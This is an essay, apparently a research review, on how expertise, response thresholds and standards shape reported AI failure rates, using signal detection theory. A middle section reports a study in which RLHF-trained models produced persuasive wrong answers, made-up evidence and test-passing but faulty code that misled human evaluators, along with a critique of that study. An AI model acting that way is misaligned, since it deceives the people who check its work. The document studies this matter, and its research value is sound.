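Experts' most obvious advantage is that they have knowledge to check a claim against. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested AI-written definitions for ontologies, the structured vocabularies scientists use to label things such as cell types and diseases. People who edit and maintain ontologies scored AI-written and human-written definitions from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which, and could also rate their own confidence. The least confident evaluators scored the two kinds about equally, but the gap in favor of human-written definitions grew as confidence rose.

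Strictness alone wouldn't explain that pattern, because a stricter evaluator would mark down both kinds of definition. But the human definitions were already in published ontologies, so the most confident evaluators may have recognised some of them. The scores also don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

Experts also tend to know where faults lie. Fingerprint examiners, for example, are better than novices at finding specific features in a print, according to studies cited in *Beyond minutiae*. Less experienced people may look for the wrong things. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to tell AI-written articles from human ones. Those with little experience of AI writing took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought humans were more likely to write grammatically correct sentences, but the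 human articles contained more errors.

Detection also depends on how evaluators check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of how training on human feedback affects human checking, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had programmers judge whether AI-written programs were correct. In a pilot, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's creators, who had no time limit, had written an average of 34 per problem. Bad tests can also cause false alarms. The researchers dropped some applicants who gave programs input in the wrong format and then marked the programs as faulty.

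### Fingerprint examiners

Some of the clearest comparisons of experts and novices come from fingerprint examination. This work resembles reviewing AI output because a database search suggests a possible match for a crime-scene print, and an examiner decides whether the suggestion is right. Researchers can run tests with prints whose source they know, so they can count both false matches and missed matches.

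Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, tested 37 examiners from Australian police forces and 37 undergraduates. The examiners rejected all but 3 of the 444 pairs that looked similar but came from different people, and wrongly rejected 8% of the true matches. If a pair from different people counts as a fault, the examiners' d' was about 3.9. The students rejected only 45% of the similar pairs from different people, and wrongly rejected more of the true matches than the examiners did. A different threshold for rejecting pairs can't explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction.

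Later experiments used harder conditions. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) tested 44 examiners and 44 novices on pairs of prints from real cases, chosen because they were very hard to tell apart. They matched each examiner with a novice of the same gender and similar age and education, who judged the same 24 pairs. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 examiners and 36 novices had 20 seconds for each decision.

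Both studies treat a true match as the signal, but the table treats a wrong match as the signal because a reviewer is looking for faults. This leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

| Study | Group | Wrong matches rejected (H) | True matches rejected (F) | d' | c | Share of all pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues | Experts | 88% | 23% | 1.92 | −0.22 | 56% |
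| Robson and colleagues | Novices | 48% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 39% |
| *Collective intelligence* | Experts | 91.5% | 29% | 1.93 | −0.41 | 60% |
| *Collective intelligence* | Novices | 50% | 29% | 0.55 | 0.28 | 40% |

The last column is equivalent to a reported failure rate. About half of the pairs in each study were wrong matches, so the novices reported too few failures and the experts somewhat too many. The experts reported more because they caught far more of the wrong matches. Their false-alarm rate was the same as the novices' in *Collective intelligence* and lower in the study by Robson and colleagues.

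The novices in that study could have reached the experts' reported rate of 56% just by rejecting pairs more readily. But with a d' of 0.48, they would have caught only about 66% of the wrong matches and rejected about 47% of the true ones.

A little training may lead people to report more faults before it makes them better at finding faults. In *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) describe an experiment that included two groups of trainees. The new trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience were about as accurate as qualified fingerprint examiners with more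 than seventeen.

The d' values in the table are approximate because they come from rates averaged over each group, which usually understates people's sensitivity if they use different thresholds. Fingerprint examination is also an unusually narrow skill. Examiners spend thousands of hours on one kind of judgement about one kind of image, while someone who reviews AI output may check a contract and a spreadsheet on the same day. The fingerprint studies show that expertise can greatly improve detection, but they don't show how much it helps with AI output.

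### Recognising AI-written text

The experiment by Russell and colleagues deals more directly with AI, but it tests whether people can recognise AI authorship rather than errors, and an AI-written article can be entirely accurate. The researchers did not study factual accuracy, and they chose articles that took no specialist knowledge to judge.

The researchers first asked five people to identify which of 60 articles were written by AI. Human journalists wrote half of the articles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as a human one. One person, who edited AI-written text daily, classified almost all of them correctly, while the other four did little better than guessing. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the top performer's, and all of them did well on the same articles.

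The five experts caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 3.3 and a c of 0.2. The four nonexperts caught 57% and wrongly flagged 52%, for a d' of about 0.1 and a c of −0.1. The experts were far better at telling the two kinds of article apart, while flagging fewer articles overall.

Recruiting people who resembled a top performer probably did little to exaggerate the gap, because the researchers chose the four newcomers for their background, before seeing how they would do. Even without the highest scorer, the experts' average hit rate would be about 92%. The sample of only nine people is a bigger limitation. The participants also differed in more than experience with AI, since people who edit for a living may be more careful readers anyway.

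The nonexperts were confident too, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale against the experts' 4.4. Toro and colleagues found that confidence correlated with the ability to tell good definitions from weaker ones, but all their evaluators worked with ontologies and probably had some sense of the limits of their knowledge, which complete beginners may lack.

Fluency with AI could help people find some errors, because the style of a text sometimes reveals problems with its content. One expert noticed that every person quoted in an AI-written article spoke in the same way and concluded that the quotes were fake, which would be a serious fault in journalism whoever wrote it. But a reviewer who treats AI-sounding prose as evidence of error will flag many correct answers.

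### Experts checking an AI grader

*EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, tested twelve experts on planted errors. The experts caught only 44% of the errors (d' of about 1.13), although they knew that the AI could be wrong and had scored every video themselves before seeing its gradings.

The experts were teachers rather than specialists in the subjects of the videos, which covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They all had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The researchers excluded any planted errors that viewers could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore measures how well teachers check gradings against a video they have watched.

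One natural error shows how much subject knowledge can matter. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA replication in prophase I, when it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI system caught the mistake, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one had commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

The experts also seldom revised their own scores after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The researchers take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, but the low revision rate doesn't show that, because an expert who rejected a planted score had no reason to change their own. A study that looked only for changed scores would still have missed many of the errors the experts detected.

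*EduPanel* had no novice group, so it is unclear whether a d' of 1.13 is much better than novices would achieve on the same gradings, or no better.

### Sensitivity depends on the outputs

A reviewer's d' depends on the outputs as well as on the reviewer. If the faulty outputs start to look more like the sound ones, the two curves move closer together and d', which is the distance between them, falls, even if the reviewer knows just as much and tries just as hard.

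*EduPanel* tested one group of experts on planted scores that differed from the AI's original scores by two, three or four points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The false-alarm rate was 10% for all three error sizes because it was calculated from the same correct outputs.

| Size of planted error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
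|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 10% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 10% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 10% | 1.41 |

The same experts had a d' almost twice as high for the largest errors as for the smallest, so a study that planted only four-point errors would have made them look much more skilled.

Fingerprint examiners' advantage also depends on what they are looking at. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, examiners and novices had to find the odd one out in a set of images. The examiners were much more accurate with fingerprints, but had no reliable advantage with upside-down faces. Knowing where to look can also make people less likely to see a fault somewhere else. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, researchers hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint, and examiners were less likely than novices to notice it, although they spent about twice as long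 on that print. The examiners were still better at the matching task, with no false matches compared with 25% for the novices.

For people who review AI output, the most important change is often a new model. Russell and colleagues tested their five experts on further sets of articles, including some by o1-pro, a then-new OpenAI model. Four of the five still did well. The fifth had caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but caught 17% of those by o1-pro. With the usual correction for zero counts, this expert's d' fell from about 2.5 to 1.2. The expert had relied too much on contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

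The researchers then asked all five experts which clues they used, and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The fifth expert caught none of these articles. The majority verdict of the five was still right every time, partly because the experts relied on different clues. But anyone who had hired only the fifth expert, because of the GPT-4o results, would have missed every o1-pro article.

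### When training makes errors more convincing

A new model's errors might be harder to spot, either by chance or because of how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process can reward answers for looking right.

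Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and compared each model's outputs before and after RLHF. For the questions, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the simple tests the programmers tended to write.

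Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage as they did so. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and nobody judged the same question twice. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

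Training barely improved the share of correct outputs, but evaluators approved more outputs afterward. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong output that an evaluator accepts, which counts here as a miss. The hit rates below are 100% minus their false-positive rates, and cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Change in approval (points) | Change in evaluators' error rate (points) |
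|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 59% | 35% | +6.0 | +15.6 |
| Questions, general preferences | 53% | 30% | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 70% | 52% | +14.3 | +14.4 |

Hits could fall because evaluators became less willing to flag anything (a higher threshold) rather than less able to detect faults (lower sensitivity). False-alarm rates would settle this, but the researchers don't report them. The last two columns still allow a rough check. Accepting more wrong outputs raises approval and the error rate by the same amount, while accepting more correct outputs raises approval but lowers the error rate. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, subtracting the change in approval from the change in the error rate and halving the result gives the change in false alarms, as a share of all outputs.

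By this calculation, false alarms rose by about five points in the first setting, fell by one point in the second and stayed the same in the third. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms along with hits. Since false alarms hardly fell, most of the lost hits probably reflect lower sensitivity, meaning that the evaluators had become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

The evaluators seem to have tried just as hard after the training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the tests were less useful, because some wrong programs now passed all of them, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests. On the questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were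 more consistent, and evaluators found its made-up evidence more convincing.

Nobody in the study was a novice at the task, but the researchers did not compare people with different levels of skill. The results therefore can't show whether more expert reviewers would have missed fewer of the convincing errors. The time limits also matter, because three minutes is very little time to review a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words.

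### The challenge to Wen and colleagues

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model lacked the information to work out the right answer. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Because neither the model nor the reward models could reliably identify the right answer, training could reward little except persuasive writing.

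Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the general-preferences setting with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, as it had when they reran the original setup. So the original result seems to have depended on the older model or other details of the training, as well as on the missing text.

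For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not rerun the training for that task or for the other question-answering setting. By their account, the original researchers replied that the information was limited deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

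The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for whether a reviewer's sensitivity depends on the outputs, because similar evaluators with the same time limits missed more errors in outputs produced after the training than before it, regardless of why the trained models wrote as they did. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human part of the experiment, and nothing they found suggests a problem with it.

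The effect on a reported failure rate can be large. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are wrong both before and after training, and reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. With the programmers' original hit rate of 70%, the reported rate would be 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 34%. With the later hit rate of 52%, it would be about 27%, and the model would seem to have improved. If an analyst corrected for the reviewers' mistakes using the old hit rate, the estimate would be (0.268 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 28% instead of 40%. An accurate correction would require measuring the reviewers' hit rate again on the new model's outputs.

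## A lower threshold for calling something a failure

Experts may also report more failures because they need less evidence to flag an output, even if they are no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Research on police officers and on false news shows how easily people mistake a lower threshold for greater skill.

### Detectives who see more lies

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) compared 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario with 40 college students, half of whom had been trained in interrogation techniques. Each participant watched a video of eight suspects, four of them guilty, repeatedly denying that they took part in a crime. The participants judged whether each suspect was lying and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

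The investigators were no better than the students at telling liars from truthful suspects, but they were more confident in their judgements. People with more training and experience were also more likely to answer "deceit". Meissner and Kassin found the same tendency in a review of earlier research and called it "investigator bias". If a lie counts as the failure, training and experience had lowered the threshold for reporting one. A test that used only lying suspects would have made the investigators look better at detecting lies.

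Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment on training alone. Volunteers committed one of four mock crimes and then denied it in a taped interview. Some of the people who judged the tapes had learned to spot deception with the Reid technique, which many police forces use to question suspects. The trained judges were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones.

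Each person in the 2002 study judged only four guilty and four innocent suspects, so the study could easily have missed a small difference in sensitivity. The tapes may also have shown few signs of lying. In the training experiment, observers as a whole could not reliably tell liars from truthful suspects, and experience can't help much if the two look alike. Fingerprint examiners do far better than novices, but they have visible details to compare. An expert who checks an AI system's claim against known facts is probably more like the fingerprint examiner, while one who judges an answer by its tone may be more like the detective.

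### Games that teach people to spot false news

In the browser game *Bad News*, the player plays a fake-news creator who gathers followers with techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Both are based on the idea that a small dose of manipulation can protect people against it later, as a vaccine does. In the original studies, people rated headlines or social media posts before and after playing. Their belief in false items fell, and the researchers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

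Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers, which covered eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups that played Tetris or no game. They used ROC curves to separate people's ability to tell true items from false ones from their readiness to call items false. Because they treat true news as the signal, they describe people who call more items false as responding "more conservatively". If a false item counts as the fault, the same people have a lower threshold for reporting a fault.

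| Change after playing, in standard deviations | Game | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Readiness to call items false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Only the second difference is statistically significant. Players had become more sceptical of news in general, but there was no clear sign that they had become better at telling true from false.

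This was easy to miss in the original analyses. In a 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues, participants rated 18 false posts and three true ones, but the published analysis left out the true ones. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, they found that the area under the ROC curve had barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75, while players had become much more willing to call posts false.

Including true items doesn't solve the problem if they are too easy to recognise as true. The first study of *Bad News* found a small improvement in discrimination among 13,564 players. But its true headlines were about Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, which most players already knew about. Players rated their reliability at an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game, so even a very sceptical player had little reason to doubt them afterwards. The false headlines were made up, and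 a reader could not be sure about them. A test of people who review AI output would have the same flaw if its sound outputs were obviously sound. The false-alarm rate would stay near zero even if reviewers flagged more readily, so a lower threshold would look like better detection.

A larger fall in belief in false items than in true ones also doesn't show whether discrimination improved or only the threshold changed. ROC curves are not straight, so a lower threshold can change the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by different amounts. In the earlier example, experts have the same d' as novices and differ only in threshold, but their hit rate is 10 points higher and their false-alarm rate only 5 points higher.

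### The dispute over the games

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) has since reported four replications by student teams in Canada, with 353 participants in total. Each team used 24 false posts and eight true ones. After the game, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and by 0.51 for true ones. Players did not get better at telling the two apart.

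A study in India was an apparent exception, with an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations, but all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination, but none in response bias either.

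One response from researchers who work on the games has been to add exercises that give players feedback, as Leder, Schellinger and colleagues did in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In one of their experiments, according to figures compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with the exercises and fell by 0.05 without them. The shift in response bias was also smaller, at 0.16 with the exercises compared with 0.35 without them. The effects are small, but they suggest that feedback may improve people's judgement more than the game alone does.

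Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) gave the broader reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found more scepticism but no better ability to tell true news from false. But the 2023 reanalysis also used the group's data, so the source of the data can't fully explain why the two reanalyses disagree. The reanalyses also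 differed in which experiments they covered and which statistical methods they used. It remains unclear whether the games teach people to recognise false news, but both sides now agree that studies must also measure how belief in true news changes.

### What moves a threshold

A person's threshold depends partly on how common they expect faults to be and partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe changing the share of signals and changing the payoffs as classic ways to move thresholds in experiments.

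A specialist whose colleagues send over only suspicious AI outputs will see many failures and may come to expect them everywhere. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*. People who often encounter discrimination may become better at recognising it, or they may come to expect it and so need less evidence to see it in a new case. Either change would lead them to report more discrimination, so only a test that includes fair decisions can show which has happened.

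Accountability gives reviewers a reason to flag more if they expect blame for every missed fault, and a reason to flag less if they have to defend each flag to an annoyed product team. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recount an example from the 1940s, when psychologists flashed words on a screen and found that people needed longer to report taboo words than neutral ones. Some took this as evidence that the mind shields itself from upsetting words. Critics suggested that participants had seen the words but wanted to be sure before saying something obscene in front of a professor.

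Instructions can have the opposite effect. Police sometimes use a method called the cognitive interview, which includes telling witnesses to report everything they remember. Witnesses are then likely to report more true memories and more false ones. A researcher who counted only the true memories might conclude that the method improves memory.

Jakob and colleagues tested the effect of harm directly. Participants learned a rule for deciding which employees deserved a pay rise, then flagged any of a company panel's decisions that they suspected were biased. They were more willing to flag a decision when the panel had refused a rise than when it had granted one. Harm had a large effect on response bias and only a small one on sensitivity. But a later experiment in the same series traced this effect to what participants thought a fair standard would be. A difference in c may therefore reflect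 a different standard rather than a different demand for evidence.

Warnings can also make people flag more without helping them choose what to flag. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is just as general, since it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. It may still help someone who trusts the system too much.

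After training, a reviewer may flag more outputs because they have decided to accept weaker evidence of failure, or because every output now looks more suspicious to them. For example, a reviewer who has just learned that AI systems invent citations may see any unfamiliar citation as a bad sign, even a real one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that both changes can produce identical hit and false-alarm rates, so those rates can't be used to tell them apart. The right remedy depends on which change occurred. A reviewer who flags too readily may need to hear what harm false alarms do, while one who misreads sound outputs needs to see more of them, such as real citations to obscure papers.

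### When an AI system makes a recommendation

Help from an AI system can shift a person's threshold too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants had to decide whether a given theme was present among them. They did ten with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

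The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or, overall, in d'. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower threshold (c) for saying that a theme was present. Compared with the group that had no help, c was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who also had the exploration tool and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, c did not differ significantly from that of the group with no help. These people took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

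People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, but the result shows only that more knowledgeable people did not have generally higher or lower thresholds. To test susceptibility, the researchers would need to compare how far the recommendations moved the thresholds of people with more and less knowledge. All the participants were also lay people, so none was an expert in the usual sense.

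Participants in this experiment were looking for a word theme, not for errors in an AI system's work, so a lower threshold meant saying "yes, the theme is there" on less evidence. When someone reviews an AI system's answer, the AI's influence favors accepting that answer, which might lead the reviewer to flag less. The experiment shows that AI advice can change a threshold while accuracy stays the same, but it doesn't show which way the threshold would move in a review of AI output.

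### Finding the best threshold

A low threshold can be the right choice. If an AI system summarises medical records, a missed drug allergy could kill someone, while a false alarm may take two minutes of a doctor's time. A reviewer of these summaries should flag an output on fairly weak evidence.

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer who sees a certain amount of evidence should flag the output if letting it through would cost more on average than flagging it:

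P(faulty given the evidence) × cost of miss > P(sound given the evidence) × cost of false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is faulty are the odds before anyone looked at it, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often that evidence occurs with faulty outputs than with sound ones. Substituting this and rearranging gives the lowest likelihood ratio at which the reviewer should flag:

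likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

To convert this to c, we can measure the evidence, x, from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The faulty curve then peaks at d'/2 and the sound curve at −d'/2. If the curves are equally wide, dividing the height of one by the height of the other gives a likelihood ratio of e raised to the power d'x. At the cut-off, x equals c, so:

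c = ln(likelihood ratio) / d'

The table applies this to a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and an AI system that fails 5% of the time, or on 50 of 1,000 outputs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio | c | H | F | Faults caught per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 6 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 22 | 48 | 7% |
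| 20 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 39 | 225 | 26% |

In every row, the true failure rate is 5%, the reviewer is equally skilled, and the threshold is the best one given how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. But the reported failure rate ranges from 0.9% to 26%. If novices considered both kinds of mistake equally bad and experts considered a miss 20 times worse, the experts would report almost 30 times as many failures without being any better at finding them.

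When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this reviewer does best by flagging almost nothing, which leads to only two or three fewer mistakes per 1,000 outputs than accepting everything unread. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, about 85% of the reviewer's flags are wrong at the best threshold, but using the threshold from the first row instead would roughly double the total harm from mistakes.

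The same reasoning casts some doubt on whether the recommendations in the word-puzzle experiment biased people. Benk and Miller estimate that participants without help had a c of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If about half of the puzzles had a theme and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best c would have been zero. The recommendations would then have moved people closer to the best threshold, although their accuracy did not measurably improve.

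### When faults are rare

The formula also shows why a sensible reviewer may miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer. If missing a fault is as bad as flagging a sound output, the best threshold for a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 catches 77% of faults when half of the outputs are faulty, 43% when a fifth are, and 11% when a twentieth are. The reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones is the same in each case. But when faults are rare, a suspicious output is more likely to be a sound one that looks odd, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify a flag.

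People do seem to adjust this way. In most of the *Bad News* experiments, few items were true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that participants may gradually have learned this and become less willing to call anything true. The control groups fit this explanation, because they also became slightly more willing to call items false, although they had not played the game. Graham and colleagues saw the same small shift in their control group, which rated three false posts for every true one.

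This evidence is indirect because those studies did not compare groups that saw different shares of true items. Rarity also can't explain all of the shift. In the *Go Viral!* experiment that had a control group, there were equal numbers of true and false items, and players still became more willing to call items false.

Faults are usually rare in reviews of AI output, so a reviewer who passes several hundred good answers in a row may start to need more evidence before flagging an answer. An expert who sees mostly difficult or disputed cases would not change in this way, and would report more failures than the reviewer on the same batch even if both had the same d'.

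Expectations can also be out of date. AI models improve quickly, and someone with long experience of them may remember how often the old ones failed. Suppose that a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, and that the true failure rate has fallen from 20% to 5%. A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who still expects 20% will set c at about −0.15 instead of 0.89. This reviewer catches 82% of the faults but wrongly flags 27% of the sound outputs, and reports a failure rate of 30%. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, the reviewer's mistakes do about 306 units per 1,000 outputs, compared with 250 from accepting everything without review.

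Hit rates are also hard to measure when faults are rare. A batch of 100 outputs with a 5% failure rate contains five faults, so catching one more raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks, because each task contains few errors.

Researchers can get around the shortage by planting extra faults, but reviewers may respond by flagging more readily. The correction for reviewers' mistakes would then be wrong, because it assumes H and F stay the same when the failure rate changes. Suppose half of the outputs are faulty in a calibration batch and 5% are in normal work. A reviewer has a d' of 1.5 and in each setting uses the threshold that is best when misses and false alarms are equally bad. In the calibration batch, H is 0.77 and F is 0.23. In normal work, the reviewer reports a failure rate of 0.9%, which the correction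 turns into a "true" failure rate of about −40%. Real reviewers probably adjust less completely, but even a partial adjustment would make the corrected rate too low.

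## A different standard: when experts count other things as failures

Experts may also report more failures because they count as failures some defects that other people see just as clearly but accept.

### A program that works but gets rejected

Suppose someone reports that an open-source program crashes when it opens an empty file, and an AI system writes a fix. The program already has a function that handles empty files, but instead of calling it, the AI copies its forty lines elsewhere in the code and changes one line. The crash stops, the program passes all its tests, and the person who reported the crash is satisfied. But a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the software, rejects the change because anyone who later corrects a mistake in one copy will have to remember to correct the other.

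The user and the maintainer can both see the copied lines, and neither doubts that they are copies, so a difference in threshold can't explain why they disagree.

Part of the disagreement may still be about facts. The maintainer expects the second copy to cause trouble, and the user might accept the objection if convinced of that. A researcher could ask both to imagine that nobody will ever edit the file again. If the maintainer would then accept the change, the two may both want software that keeps working and differ only in what they expect to happen. If the maintainer would still reject it, they have different standards.

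### Telling a standard from a threshold

Researchers can separate the two reasons by collecting defect labels, where each reviewer lists every defect they noticed and says how sure they are that it is real before deciding whether the output fails. They can also give both groups the same written rubric for what counts as a failure. A third option is to settle the facts, for example by running the program in front of everyone, and then ask for a second verdict. The table shows the expected result of each check if experts report more failures for only one of these reasons.

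| Why experts report more | Defect labels | With a shared rubric | After everyone has seen the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Only the experts list the defect | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| Lower threshold | Both list it as a possibility, but only the experts flag it | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| Wider standard | Both are sure of it, but only the experts call it a failure | Gap closes | Gap remains |

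Real results will be harder to interpret. A rubric that mentions duplicated code may prompt novices to look for it, which could improve their detection as well as change their standard. If a rubric requires "readable" code, each reviewer still has to decide what is readable. Novices may also defer to the experts when they give a second verdict. Researchers can reduce that risk by collecting the second verdicts privately and not saying who raised each defect.

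Labels also let an analyst recalculate the failure rate under either standard. In the earlier example of a wider standard, 20 of 100 outputs failed by the novices' definition, and another 15 failed only by the experts'. With labels, the analyst could report both 20% and 35% and say which defects make up the difference.

### Maintainers and automated tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system writes a code change for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects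 had merged into their software. METR did not tell them who had written each change, although they may have guessed some from the style.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR used this rate as a baseline, dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%. Acceptance of AI changes averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score with this scaling and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about 33% after scaling.

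The choice of standard also greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests, but only about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR warns that the exact figures are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but it considers the large difference between them reliable.

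The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons work as defect labels, and they show that the maintainers' wider standard explains only part of the gap, since only the code-quality rejections depend on it. A maintainer who finds that a change doesn't fix a crash it was meant to fix has detected a fault that the tests missed and that the user would also want to know about.

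The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes that passed the tests but didn't work properly than its predecessor did. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A user who cared only about working code might therefore rank the models differently than a maintainer would. But METR recorded only one main reason per change, so the figures don't show how many buggy changes would also have failed on quality.

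The scaled gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest may have a stricter standard, but one person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the study can't separate the project's standard from that person's.

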